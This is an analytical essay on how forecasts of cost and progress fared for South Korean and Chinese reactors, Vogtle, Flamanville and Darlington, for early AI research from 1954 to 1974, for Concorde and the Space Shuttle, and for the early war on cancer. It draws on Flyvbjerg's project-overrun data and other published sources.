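South Korea began by importing a Westinghouse reactor, and later settled on one design and built it repeatedly. Its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, had an overnight cost of $3,527 a kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. The cost fell to $1,690 for two reactors begun in 1997, then rose to between $1,762 and $2,061 for the larger model that followed. Taking just the first and last of the 28 reactors in the data, the cost fell by about 11 to 13 per cent with each doubling of the number built, which is a respectable learning rate if the utility's accounts are right. But going from 1 reactor to 28 is fewer than five doublings, and it took South Korea about four decades.

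China has built on a larger scale, with 58 reactors operating in 2024. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) compiled construction costs from public sources in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* They found that Chinese costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed largely stable since, while American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. A Chinese reactor usually takes five or six years to build, and a French or American one takes roughly twice as long.

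Liu and colleagues think costs fell mainly because Chinese parts, some of which cost half as much, replaced imported ones. Cheap state loans, steady demand and consistent regulation helped. If they are right, most of the saving came from a change of supplier, which a country can make only once. China then built most of its fleet at roughly constant cost, so its learning rate over that period was close to zero. That is far better than the American record but well short of what the planners' guidelines assume. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, Liu called the data "a very mixed picture" for optimists and pessimists alike. There are few independent checks on Chinese costs.

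### Vogtle, Flamanville and Darlington

More than 400 nuclear reactors in 32 countries supply about 10 per cent of the world's electricity, according to the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank. Western countries' attempts to build more since 2000 have gone badly.

Two American projects, each for a pair of AP1000 reactors, were meant to restart the industry. The owners of the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The pair at Vogtle in Georgia now produce power. Pielke puts their total cost at about $35 billion for 2,228 megawatts. The first estimate was $14 billion. In 2010 dollars, Vogtle's overnight cost was about $7,700 a kilowatt, 3.2 times the 2003 estimate of $2,400 for the AP1000. The multiple was the same for plants begun in 1972 and 1973.

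Construction at Vogtle started before the engineering was ready, suppliers delivered parts late and incomplete, and few workers had built a reactor before. Crews there and at V.C. Summer took eight to thirteen times as long to place concrete as industry guidelines assume. The second Vogtle reactor cost less than the first, so there was some learning. Pielke takes this as a sign that reactors built in a run of ten would be much cheaper. That is possible, but two reactors at one site are weak evidence, and for three of the four older American designs, the first plant built was the cheapest.

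EDF did no better with Flamanville 3, a single large reactor in Normandy with a new design. Its first budget was €3.3 billion in 2010 euros. The Institut Avant-garde's *Relancer le nucléaire* (2025) cites the French auditor's total of €23 billion in 2023 euros. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference.

Designers of small modular reactors hope to escape this pattern by trading the supposed economies of size for simpler plants, more factory work and longer production runs. Supporters expect learning rates of up to 10 per cent. Even at that rate, a builder would need to complete about 95 reactors before one cost half as much as the first.

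The first such plant in a G7 country is under construction at Darlington in Ontario, where Ontario Power Generation (OPG) plans four reactors of 300 megawatts each. In May 2025 the province approved a budget of 20.9 billion Canadian dollars, including 7.7 billion for the first unit and the systems all four will share. That leaves 4.4 billion for each of the other three, or 43 per cent less than the first. Shared systems explain some of this gap, but the budget may also be based on the builders learning quickly.

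Eighteen months later, in November 2026, OPG said that the first unit would miss both its budget and its target date of October 2030 (World Nuclear News, *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit*, 2026). OPG blamed unfinished engineering by the designer, GE Vernova Hitachi, which had delayed construction and suppliers. The designer replied that procurement, inflation and geopolitical risks had also contributed. Later units may still get cheaper, but even with a smaller reactor, OPG ran into one of the main problems at Vogtle, where construction also began before the design was complete. OPG expects to have a new cost and schedule by mid-2027.

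## Artificial intelligence, 1954 to 1974, the first predictions and when they came true

Artificial intelligence (AI) research started in the same decade as civilian nuclear power, and some of its founders were just as willing to predict when it would succeed. In January 1954, eight months before Lewis Strauss spoke of electricity too cheap to meter, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. Leon Dostert, who headed Georgetown's language institute, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages.

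### The Georgetown–IBM translation program

The program had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings and six rules. According to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the team prepared about sixty sentences, mostly about chemistry, and many were variations on a few patterns ("TNT is prepared from coal", "Alcohol is produced out of potatoes"). Some rules dealt with word order and others with choice of meaning. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean either coal or angle, so the program used the ending to choose, translating *uglya* as coal and *ugla* as angle.

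Dostert told reporters that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and take out an English one, but he estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported that he thought technical literature in general might need as many as 100 rules.

Dostert assumed that 80 times the vocabulary would need only about 17 times as many rules. That is reasonable for grammar, where one rule covers a whole class of words. But the right meaning of a word often depends on the words around it, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the vocabulary. Going from 250 entries to 20,000 raises the number of possible pairs from about 31,000 to about 200 million.

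### Dates for thinking machines

The field got its name from a funding proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for ten men to work at Dartmouth College for two months. They would start from the assumption that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make "a significant advance" that summer on at least one of several problems, including using language, forming abstractions and getting machines to improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than a lack of computing power.

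This was fairly modest compared with what followed. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk written with his colleague Allen Newell. They published it early in 1958. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
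3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

He warned his audience that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few", in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). He then said that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no date.

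The perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that learned to sort images, attracted even bolder claims. Its inventor, the psychologist Rosenblatt, was at least as enthusiastic as the newspapers that are often blamed for them. Rosenblatt (1958) introduced it as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes his claim that it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the machine had 400 light sensors, enough for a picture 20 dots wide and 20 high.

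I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, gave dates for what he called an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and take over scientific research. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy, lists several of Good's. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5 (1972 to 1989), provided that somebody built one within a century. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978, at a cost of about $500 million. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His date had moved 16 years later in eight years, and 2004, the end of his last range, passed without such a machine.

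In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he was more definite, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 30 years, that prediction fell due in 1997.

### What the early programs could do

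Simon and Newell had some grounds for confidence. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Their General Problem Solver could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion.

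The philosopher Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared these successes with what followed. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they were not. An eminent reviewer praised one of the geometry program's proofs as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found it credited to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Simon and Newell's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960.

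Even people who knew about the failed predictions made new ones that were too optimistic. In 1957 the translation researcher Erwin Reifler promised a device that could read a whole printed page within about two years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation who collected such promises, quoted Reifler's in 1959 and gave five years as the best current estimate. In 1965 there was still no versatile print reader.

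### Exponential search and the meaning of words

A computer could in theory play perfect chess by examining every legal move, every reply to it, and so on until the game ends, but the number of sequences grows too fast for this to be practical. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, estimated that a player has on average about 30 legal moves in chess and 7 in checkers, so looking n moves ahead means examining 30^n or 7^n sequences. The times below are for an imaginary computer that examines 10,000 sequences a second.

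| Moves ahead | Checkers sequences | Time | Chess sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | a quarter of a second | 810,000 | 81 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 seconds | 729 million | 20 hours |
| 8 | 5.8 million | 10 minutes | 656 billion | 2 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further ahead in chess in the same time. Each extra move takes about five doublings of computing power, or ten years if power doubles every two years. Theorem proving has the same problem. A prover can usually apply several rules at each step, so the number of possible proofs multiplies with their length.

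McCarthy and colleagues had said from the start that trying every possible answer was inefficient. Researchers hoped to use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which moves a program could ignore. Dreyfus replied that every known chess heuristic either threw out some good moves or left too many to examine. A program with poor heuristics can still check every possibility in a small problem, so the early successes were weaker evidence about harder problems than they seemed.

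Translation failed for a different reason, which is that it often requires knowledge of the things described. One reporter at the 1954 demonstration wrote that the machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework". Hutchins found no sign that the researchers had promised this. To tell that "apron" here means the paved part of an airfield and not a kitchen garment, a translator has to know where aircraft move about. Word endings were enough to choose between "coal" and "angle" in the demonstration, but they don't help with "apron". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would need "some primitive notion" of meaning, and that this was a formidable step. Good automatic translation of ordinary text arrived with the neural networks of the 2010s,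 more than fifty years after Dostert's deadline.

### Dreyfus's critique and Papert's reply

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had hired him to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI programme there. He thought AI researchers were making progress towards intelligence only in the sense that the first man to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

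Dreyfus based his main argument on how people play chess. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before making a move, yet a player can notice almost at once that an opponent's rook is undefended. Dreyfus argued that a background awareness of the whole board, rather than a very fast unconscious search through possibilities, draws the player's attention to the right area, and that the player starts counting out moves only after that. He believed that people also rely on a sense of what is essential in a problem and on an ability to live with ambiguity, and that nobody could program any of this into a digital computer. He thought significant progress in chess and translation would need an entirely different kind of machine.

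Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously, and Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a long and angry rebuttal. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus answered that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. Papert denied that the field was stagnating and compared it to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on specialised problems that outsiders might not recognise as progress. He also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first ten years, without considering what a computer with a million times their capacity might do.

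Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. That seems fair, since much of Dreyfus's evidence on translation came from specialists and is hard to dismiss as a philosopher's misunderstanding. But he was wrong about digital computers in general. Chess programs eventually beat everyone by counting out moves on an enormous scale, and the neural networks that now translate languages run on digital hardware. Papert's question about capacity was a very good one, but Dreyfus was the better guide in 1965 to what AI would achieve by 1975.

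### ALPAC, Lighthill and the first AI winter

By 1964 five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), set up to assess this research, reported that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

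Funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing soon after Minsky and Papert published a book in 1969 proving that simple perceptrons could not do certain things. For example, a single artificial neuron with two inputs cannot switch on only when exactly one input is active. The neuron gives each input a weight and switches on when the total weight of the active inputs passes a threshold. Each weight must be larger than the threshold for the neuron to switch on with either input alone, and the threshold cannot be negative, or the neuron would be on with no input at all. The two weights together then also pass the threshold, so the neuron wrongly switches on when both inputs are active. Adding a layer of neurons between the inputs and the output neuron solves the problem, but in 1969 researchers had no good general method for training such a network.

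In Britain, the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the government's science funding council in 1973. He saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the work on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect them. He blamed much of the disappointing progress on the explosive growth in the number of possibilities a program had to consider. John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth project, replied that Lighthill's division of the field left out AI's main scientific purpose, the study of problem-solving in its own right, whatever the application and however brains do it. This was a reasonable defence of the subject, but it did not explain why the results had fallen so far behind the forecasts. The government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

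People now call this period the first AI winter, a time when funding and confidence fell after expectations were not met. Researchers introduced the term in 1984 to warn about a later boom. Muehlhauser found that historians disagree about how severe the first winter was. Some date it from 1973, when the US defence research agency also reduced its support. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote that the promise of applications sustained overall funding through the 1970s, and dated the field's "boomtimes" from about 1975. A student who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 remembered "explosive growth". The loss of confidence in human-level AI is much better documented than a general collapse in funding. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard that goal was.

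### Predictions that later writers got wrong

Some of the most quoted forecasts from these years read differently in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon said people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with people face to face. Simon was therefore not predicting that machines would replace everyone, but he did predict that they would be technologically able to do all human work by 1980, and they were not.

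The most extravagant quotation may be an invention. In November 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, was careless elsewhere in the article. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found for that dates from 1981. Minsky's 1967 forecast, which was also optimistic, is a safer guide to what he believed.

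Other researchers were more cautious, and later writers quote them less. When Minsky offered at a 1961 panel discussion to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read print faster than a person, John Pierce, the research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon wrote in 1963 that if machines ever became smarter than people, it would be "a long way in the future". He also expected nothing spectacular from simulated neurons for a decade or two unless brain research produced a breakthrough.

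The first survey on when computers would reach adult human intelligence dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. The largest group put it after 2022, a far better guess than any by Good or Minsky. Two years after *Life*'s story, a large majority of the specialists surveyed expected to wait more than 20 years. The survey cannot show what most researchers thought in 1957, because much of the disappointment had already happened by 1972.

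### Scoring Simon and Newell's four predictions

All four predictions fell due in November 1967.

| Prediction | Best claim to fulfilment | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1997 | 30 |
| Important new theorem | 1996, or 2026 on a stricter reading | 29 or 59 |
| Music that critics value | 1997, disputed | 30 |
| Most psychological theories as programs | None | 59 so far |

The chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, over six games in 1997, almost forty years after the prediction, which had allowed ten. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, noted a few months later that no major chess organisation had recognised it as a title match. That hardly matters, because Simon had made an exception in case the rules barred computers.

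For the theorem, Sullivan suggested the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s that some distinguished mathematicians had failed to solve. A program at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois solved it in 1996. Whether that fulfills the prediction depends on what Simon meant by "discover" and "important". The program proved the result but did not think up the question. Simon probably did not require that, since in the same talk he described the Logic Theorist as discovering proofs of theorems that people had given it. Importance is a bigger difficulty, because few people outside the subject had heard of the Robbins problem. Nobody doubts the importance of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, which a proof produced with AI settled in November 2026. The prediction therefore came true in 1996 on a lenient reading, or in 2026 on a strict one.

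There is no agreed date for when the music prediction came true. In his talk, Simon said that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had found the result "aesthetically interesting", so it could generously be said that the prediction had nearly come true before he made it. Forty years later, Sullivan could not name a clear match. One candidate is a program by the composer David Cope. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook its imitation of Bach for the real thing, but those listeners were not professional critics, and fooling people with an imitation is not quite the same as writing music they value. Simon never said which critics had to agree, or how many, so the prediction can't be settled the way the chess one can.

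The prediction about psychology has not come true. Psychologists use programs as theories of memory, attention and decision-making, but still state most theories in words or as statistical relationships. Newell spent much of his career working on the limitations of the early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). When his last book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*, came out in 1990, 23 years after the deadline, he was still working towards a program general enough to serve as a theory of the whole mind.

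## Concorde and the Space Shuttle, 1962 to 2011, machines that worked but cost too much

While utilities were ordering their first large reactors, governments paid for two vehicles that did most of what their engineers intended. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and the Space Shuttle took people and satellites into orbit from 1981 to 2011. But airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and each Shuttle flight cost more than twenty times what NASA had told the public to expect.

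### Forecasts of supersonic sales

The economic case for supersonic airliners depended on faster aircraft making more trips. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* reports that Robert Six, the president of Continental Airlines, told shareholders in 1959 that one would cost about two and a half times as much as a subsonic jet but be more than three times as productive. On those figures, the purchase cost per trip would be about a sixth lower.

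In November 1962, Britain and France agreed to build Concorde together. That month the British Cabinet heard that the world might buy more than 400 supersonic airliners by 1975, according to Owen (2002) in *Concorde*. One Cabinet paper put Concorde's share at "substantially less than 170". Less than three weeks later the aviation minister, Julian Amery, told his colleagues that the manufacturers could sell at least 150 to 170 Concordes.

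Sales forecasts then rose, as reactor forecasts did in the same years. In 1963 the head of the US Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, later the Federal Aviation Administration) expected to sell 115 American supersonic airliners in the ten years after 1970, according to a question in the British Parliament (Hansard, 1963). About four years later *The Supersonic Transport*, an FAA paper by Powers and Power, put the potential market for the American aircraft at up to 1,200. Forecasters at an airline conference in 1967 expected sales of 1,250 supersonic airliners of all makes between 1972 and 1978, according to FlightGlobal.

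Airline options seemed to confirm these numbers. By 1967, 16 airlines had taken 74 options on Concorde, and Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* counts another 122 on the planned Boeing. But Owen points out that the Concorde options only reserved places in the delivery queue. George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, called them "phoney orders". Yet he said in 1971 that the world might need 1,500 Concordes and later versions by the end of the century.

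The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, including four for development. By June 1976 they had sold nine, five to British Airways and four to Air France (Hansard (1976)). No other airline bought one. The two governments eventually gave the five unsold aircraft to the same two airlines and took over most of the cost of the rest.

### What Concorde cost to develop

In 1962 the British and French governments expected Concorde's development to cost £150 million to £170 million. By the end of 1973 the estimate was £1,065 million. A minister's answer in Hansard (1974) converted this to £575 million in 1962 prices, so the cost had risen about 3.6-fold in real terms and inflation accounted for the rest of the increase. Britain had expected its share to be £75 million to £85 million. By 1984 it had spent about £877 million, not adjusted for inflation, on development, production and support, according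 to Hansard (1985).

Low sales raised Concorde's development cost per aircraft more than the overrun did. A development cost of about £160 million, spread over about 160 aircraft, would have been £1 million each. Instead, £575 million was spread over 16 production aircraft, or £36 million each in the same 1962 money. The overrun multiplied the cost per aircraft by 3.6, and the shortage of buyers multiplied it by another ten.

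Henry Brooke of the Treasury told a Cabinet committee in 1962 that Concorde was not commercially viable, and he worried that neither the manufacturers nor the national airline would risk their own money. The Cabinet went ahead, partly for prestige and partly because it feared leaving the market to the Americans. Britain's new Labour government tried to withdraw in 1964, but the treaty with France had no exit clause.

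### Fuel, the sonic boom and fares

Concorde weighed 400,000 pounds at take-off. Half of that was fuel, about 2,000 pounds for each of roughly 100 passengers, and only 25,000 pounds, or 6 per cent, was payload. A 1 per cent increase in the aircraft's weight, if the designers could not offset it, would reduce the payload by 16 per cent.

An aircraft flying faster than sound also drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a sonic boom in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the route. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of the American project, reports that 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise. But more than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass and cracked plaster. The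 FAA continued to base many of its market estimates on supersonic flight over land.

The American supersonic airliner never flew. When President Kennedy proposed it in 1963, his market figures came from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Boeing's design grew from a target weight of 350,000 pounds to 750,000, which made the expected sonic boom much louder. Congress ended funding in 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion. The FAA had expected to recover its investment once Boeing delivered the 300th aircraft.

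In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, which limited Concorde's supersonic flying mostly to ocean crossings. In a June 1974 memorandum, British officials blamed Concorde's poor prospects on noise rules, the energy crisis and the new wide-bodied jets. The dates suggest that fuel prices mattered less to sales than people often assume, because Pan American and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, nine months before the oil crisis began. The overland ban was not yet in force either, but President Nixon's administration had been promising since 1969 that there would be no supersonic flights over the country. Airlines could also now buy the Boeing 747, which cost less per seat because it carried several hundred people at ordinary speed.

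Higher fuel prices did hurt Concorde once it was in service. A return ticket between New York and London or Paris cost $4,000 to $5,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASP's Cost to Soar Beyond SST*. Richard Wiggs, a veteran campaigner against the aircraft, wrote that each Concorde flew only a quarter as much as a subsonic airliner. If so, Six's calculation is badly wrong. An aircraft that costs 2.5 times as much as a subsonic jet but does only three-quarters of the work costs more than three times as much to buy per trip.

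British Airways made an operating profit at these fares, but only because the government had written off the purchase price at taxpayers' expense. Concorde could then pay its way on one or two rich routes. That was an achievement, but those routes were a very small part of the market that the forecasters had described.

The overland ban may soon end. In June 2026 the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposed replacing it with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the boom at ground level, about a twelfth of the average in Oklahoma City. The rule was still pending in late August, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Concorde would have exceeded that limit, and a new aircraft that met it would still need affordable fuel and enough buyers.

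### The case for the Shuttle

In 1969, when NASA's hopes for the Shuttle were highest, one of its senior managers aimed for a cost of $1 million to $2.5 million a flight (National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*). In February 1972, NASA publicly promised in a fact sheet, *Space Shuttle*, that the Shuttle would fly 30 to 40 times a year and replace most existing American rockets. It estimated that a launch would cost $7.7 million with liquid-fuelled boosters, or $10 million to $13 million with the solid-fuelled ones it chose soon afterwards. To test whether the project would pay, NASA assumed about 500 flights in 12 years.

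The economic case for the Shuttle depended most on the assumed number of flights. In *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, a study for NASA, Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) calculated that the Shuttle would justify its cost at 25 to 30 flights a year. They thought this left a safe margin, because the United States had launched spacecraft at about twice that rate in the 1960s. They had assumed 736 flights by 1990 in their first study, and assumed 514 or 624 in this one.

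Congressional auditors were less confident. GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) noted that NASA had raised its planned total from 581 flights to 779 in just over a year. The extra flights helped increase the claimed saving over ordinary rockets from $5.2 billion to $16 billion, though inflation accounted for some of the increase. The auditors thought the number of flights might be more uncertain than the cost of the hardware, and warned that fewer launches would make each one more expensive.

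NASA had also accepted a higher cost per flight in exchange for cheaper development. The original plan was for two fully reusable piloted stages, which Heiss and Morgenstern priced at $12.8 billion to develop and equip but only $4.6 million a flight. The White House budget office would not pay for that. NASA settled for a reusable orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, and a large fuel tank that was thrown away on each flight.

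The Shuttle worked well enough to launch the Hubble Space Telescope and carry up most of the International Space Station. It flew 135 times in 30 years, but never more than nine times in one year. In *Space Shuttle Costs*, Pielke (2011) reports that he and Radford Byerly calculated a total cost of $192 billion by 2010, in 2010 dollars. That is about $1.5 billion for each of the 131 flights up to then, or $1.2 billion counting only the years from 1982. NASA's figure of $10 million to $13 million a flight is roughly $44 million to $58 million in 2010 dollars. NASA left out development, so the fairer comparison is with $1.2 billion, which is still more than twenty times NASA's figure.

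The Shuttle's development went much better than Concorde's. Pielke and Byerly found the programme "slightly over budget and severely short in capability". NASA's error was mostly in predicting what would happen after the first launch.

### Fixed costs and few flights

NASA had to pay for launch pads, workshops and thousands of specialists whether or not a Shuttle flew. Each flight then added some costs of its own, such as fuel and a new tank. The average cost is therefore:

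cost per flight = F / n + v

Here F is the fixed cost for a year, n is the number of flights that year and v is the extra cost of one more flight. By Pielke's figures, the Shuttle flew three to eight times a year from 1997 to 2002, while annual spending stayed between about $3.8 billion and $4.1 billion in 2010 dollars. A straight line fitted to those six years gives rough estimates of $3.6 billion for F and $50 million for v.

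| Flights a year | Fixed cost per flight ($ million) | Total cost per flight ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 720 | 770 |
| 8 | 450 | 500 |
| 24 | 150 | 200 |
| 48 | 75 | 125 |

Six years is very little data, and the true v could easily be twice as high. F is much more certain, because the programme cost $5 billion in 2004, when there were no flights. If v was about $50 million, one more flight cost roughly what NASA had promised for every flight, and nearly all the rest of the cost per flight came from flying so seldom.

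Pielke said in Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011) that NASA had spoken in the early 1970s of 48 flights a year. Even at that rate, each flight would have cost $125 million according to the table, more than double the promised cost, and NASA could not have flown 48 times a year with a workforce that managed eight.

The Shuttle flew less often than planned, partly because servicing was slow. NASA told the GAO that three orbiters could handle 581 flights in 12 years, or about 16 a year for each orbiter. In 1985, the busiest year, a fleet that grew to four orbiters made nine flights in total. Technicians had to check thousands of heat-resistant tiles by hand and overhaul the main engines between missions. Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011) puts the workforce needed to service and maintain the vehicles at 35,000.

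Accidents slowed the Shuttle program further. NASA had assumed it would lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights. It lost two in 135 flights, along with their 14 crew members, and stopped flying for more than two years each time.

Low demand and slow servicing then made each other worse. With so few flights, each had to cover a large share of the fixed costs, so the Shuttle was a poor bargain without a government subsidy. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the government moved most commercial satellites to other rockets and the Air Force went back to using its own. That left fewer flights to cover the same costs, and less reason to pay for a redesign that would have made servicing faster.

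Pielke and Byerly made a better forecast in 1992, based on eight years of actual Shuttle flights and spending. They predicted an average cost of about $800 million a flight for 1991 to 2010, roughly 20 per cent below the actual figure of about $1 billion. They were also too optimistic about the flight rate, expecting eight a year when NASA averaged 4.7.

### Reusable rockets after the Shuttle

SpaceX, a private American company, eventually made reuse pay with a simpler machine, the Falcon 9. It looks like an ordinary rocket, but its first stage flies back and lands upright. SpaceX first landed a stage after an orbital launch in December 2015 and first reused one in March 2017. In 2025 it launched the Falcon 9 more than 160 times, more than the Shuttle flew in all its years of service.

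The list price of a Falcon 9 launch in the mid-2020s was about $70 million, or around $50 million in 2010 dollars, which is within the range NASA promised in 1972. The promise was only partly kept, because a reusable Falcon 9 carries about 17.5 tonnes to low orbit, while NASA had planned for 29.5, and SpaceX still throws away the second stage. The price per kilogram is about $4,000. A Shuttle carrying its full planned load at $1.5 billion a flight would have cost about $51,000 per kilogram, before adjusting for inflation since 2010.

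SpaceX also creates much of its own demand. Most of its recent launches carry satellites for Starlink, its internet service, so it doesn't have to wait for other customers to fill the schedule. Outside customers have gained less from the high flight rate, because the list price has risen slightly since the first reuse. The company's cost per launch is probably much lower than its price, but it doesn't regularly publish that cost.

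### Cost overruns by type of project

Concorde and the Shuttle are only two cases, and both are famous partly because they disappointed. The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has made the largest comparison of big projects, with data on more than 16,000 in 136 countries. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 8.5 per cent met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. Average cost overruns, after inflation, vary widely between types of project.

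| Type of project | Average overrun (%) | Share with overruns of 50% or more (%) | Average overrun in that group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120 | 55 | 204 |
| Information technology | 73 | 18 | 447 |
| Aerospace | 60 | 42 | 119 |
| Roads | 16 | 11 | 102 |
| Wind power | 13 | 7 | 97 |
| Solar power | 1 | 2 | 50 |

Concorde's development went about 260 per cent over budget in real terms, which is extreme even for aerospace. Flyvbjerg and Gardner think wind and solar farms do well because builders repeat the same small job many times, so workers learn quickly and one mistake costs little. Supersonic airliners, like reactors, are large and few, and builders find many of the problems only when they are too committed to stop.

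Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to build. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that this treats later changes to what a client wants as errors in the estimate, and that overruns are much smaller when measured from the signing of the contract. They also questioned how he had chosen his projects. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that people made the decision based on the earlier budget. He is right to start there when judging promises. The choice of projects is a more serious problem, because he used those he could get data for rather than a random sample, and outsiders cannot check the full database.

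A cost overrun also measures only the cost of building something, and the Shuttle's development overrun was fairly ordinary. The Shuttle's economics failed because forecasters overestimated how many flights customers would want and NASA could provide, and a perfect development budget would not have corrected that.

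## The war on cancer, 1969 to 2026

After the Moon landing of July 1969, campaigners wanted cancer research to be organised as NASA had organised the landing. On 9 December 1969 the *New York Times* carried a full-page advertisement that read "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, as saying "We are so close to a cure for cancer". Farber thought the country lacked only the will, and the kind of money and planning that had put a man on the Moon.

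The philanthropist Mary Lasker was behind the campaign, and her lobbyist Luke Quinn wrote the advertisement, according to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977). Lasker had been pressing Congress since the 1940s to spend more on the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the government's cancer research agency. In the 1950s she persuaded the NCI to test thousands of chemicals as possible drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* reports that the programme's first director thought a complete cure was "almost sure to follow".

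President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. It authorised $1.59 billion for cancer research over three years, though the National Cancer Institute's budgets for 1972 to 1974 came to only about $1.4 billion, according to its own figures. The institute's yearly budget still more than quadrupled, from $180 million in 1970 to $815 million in 1977.

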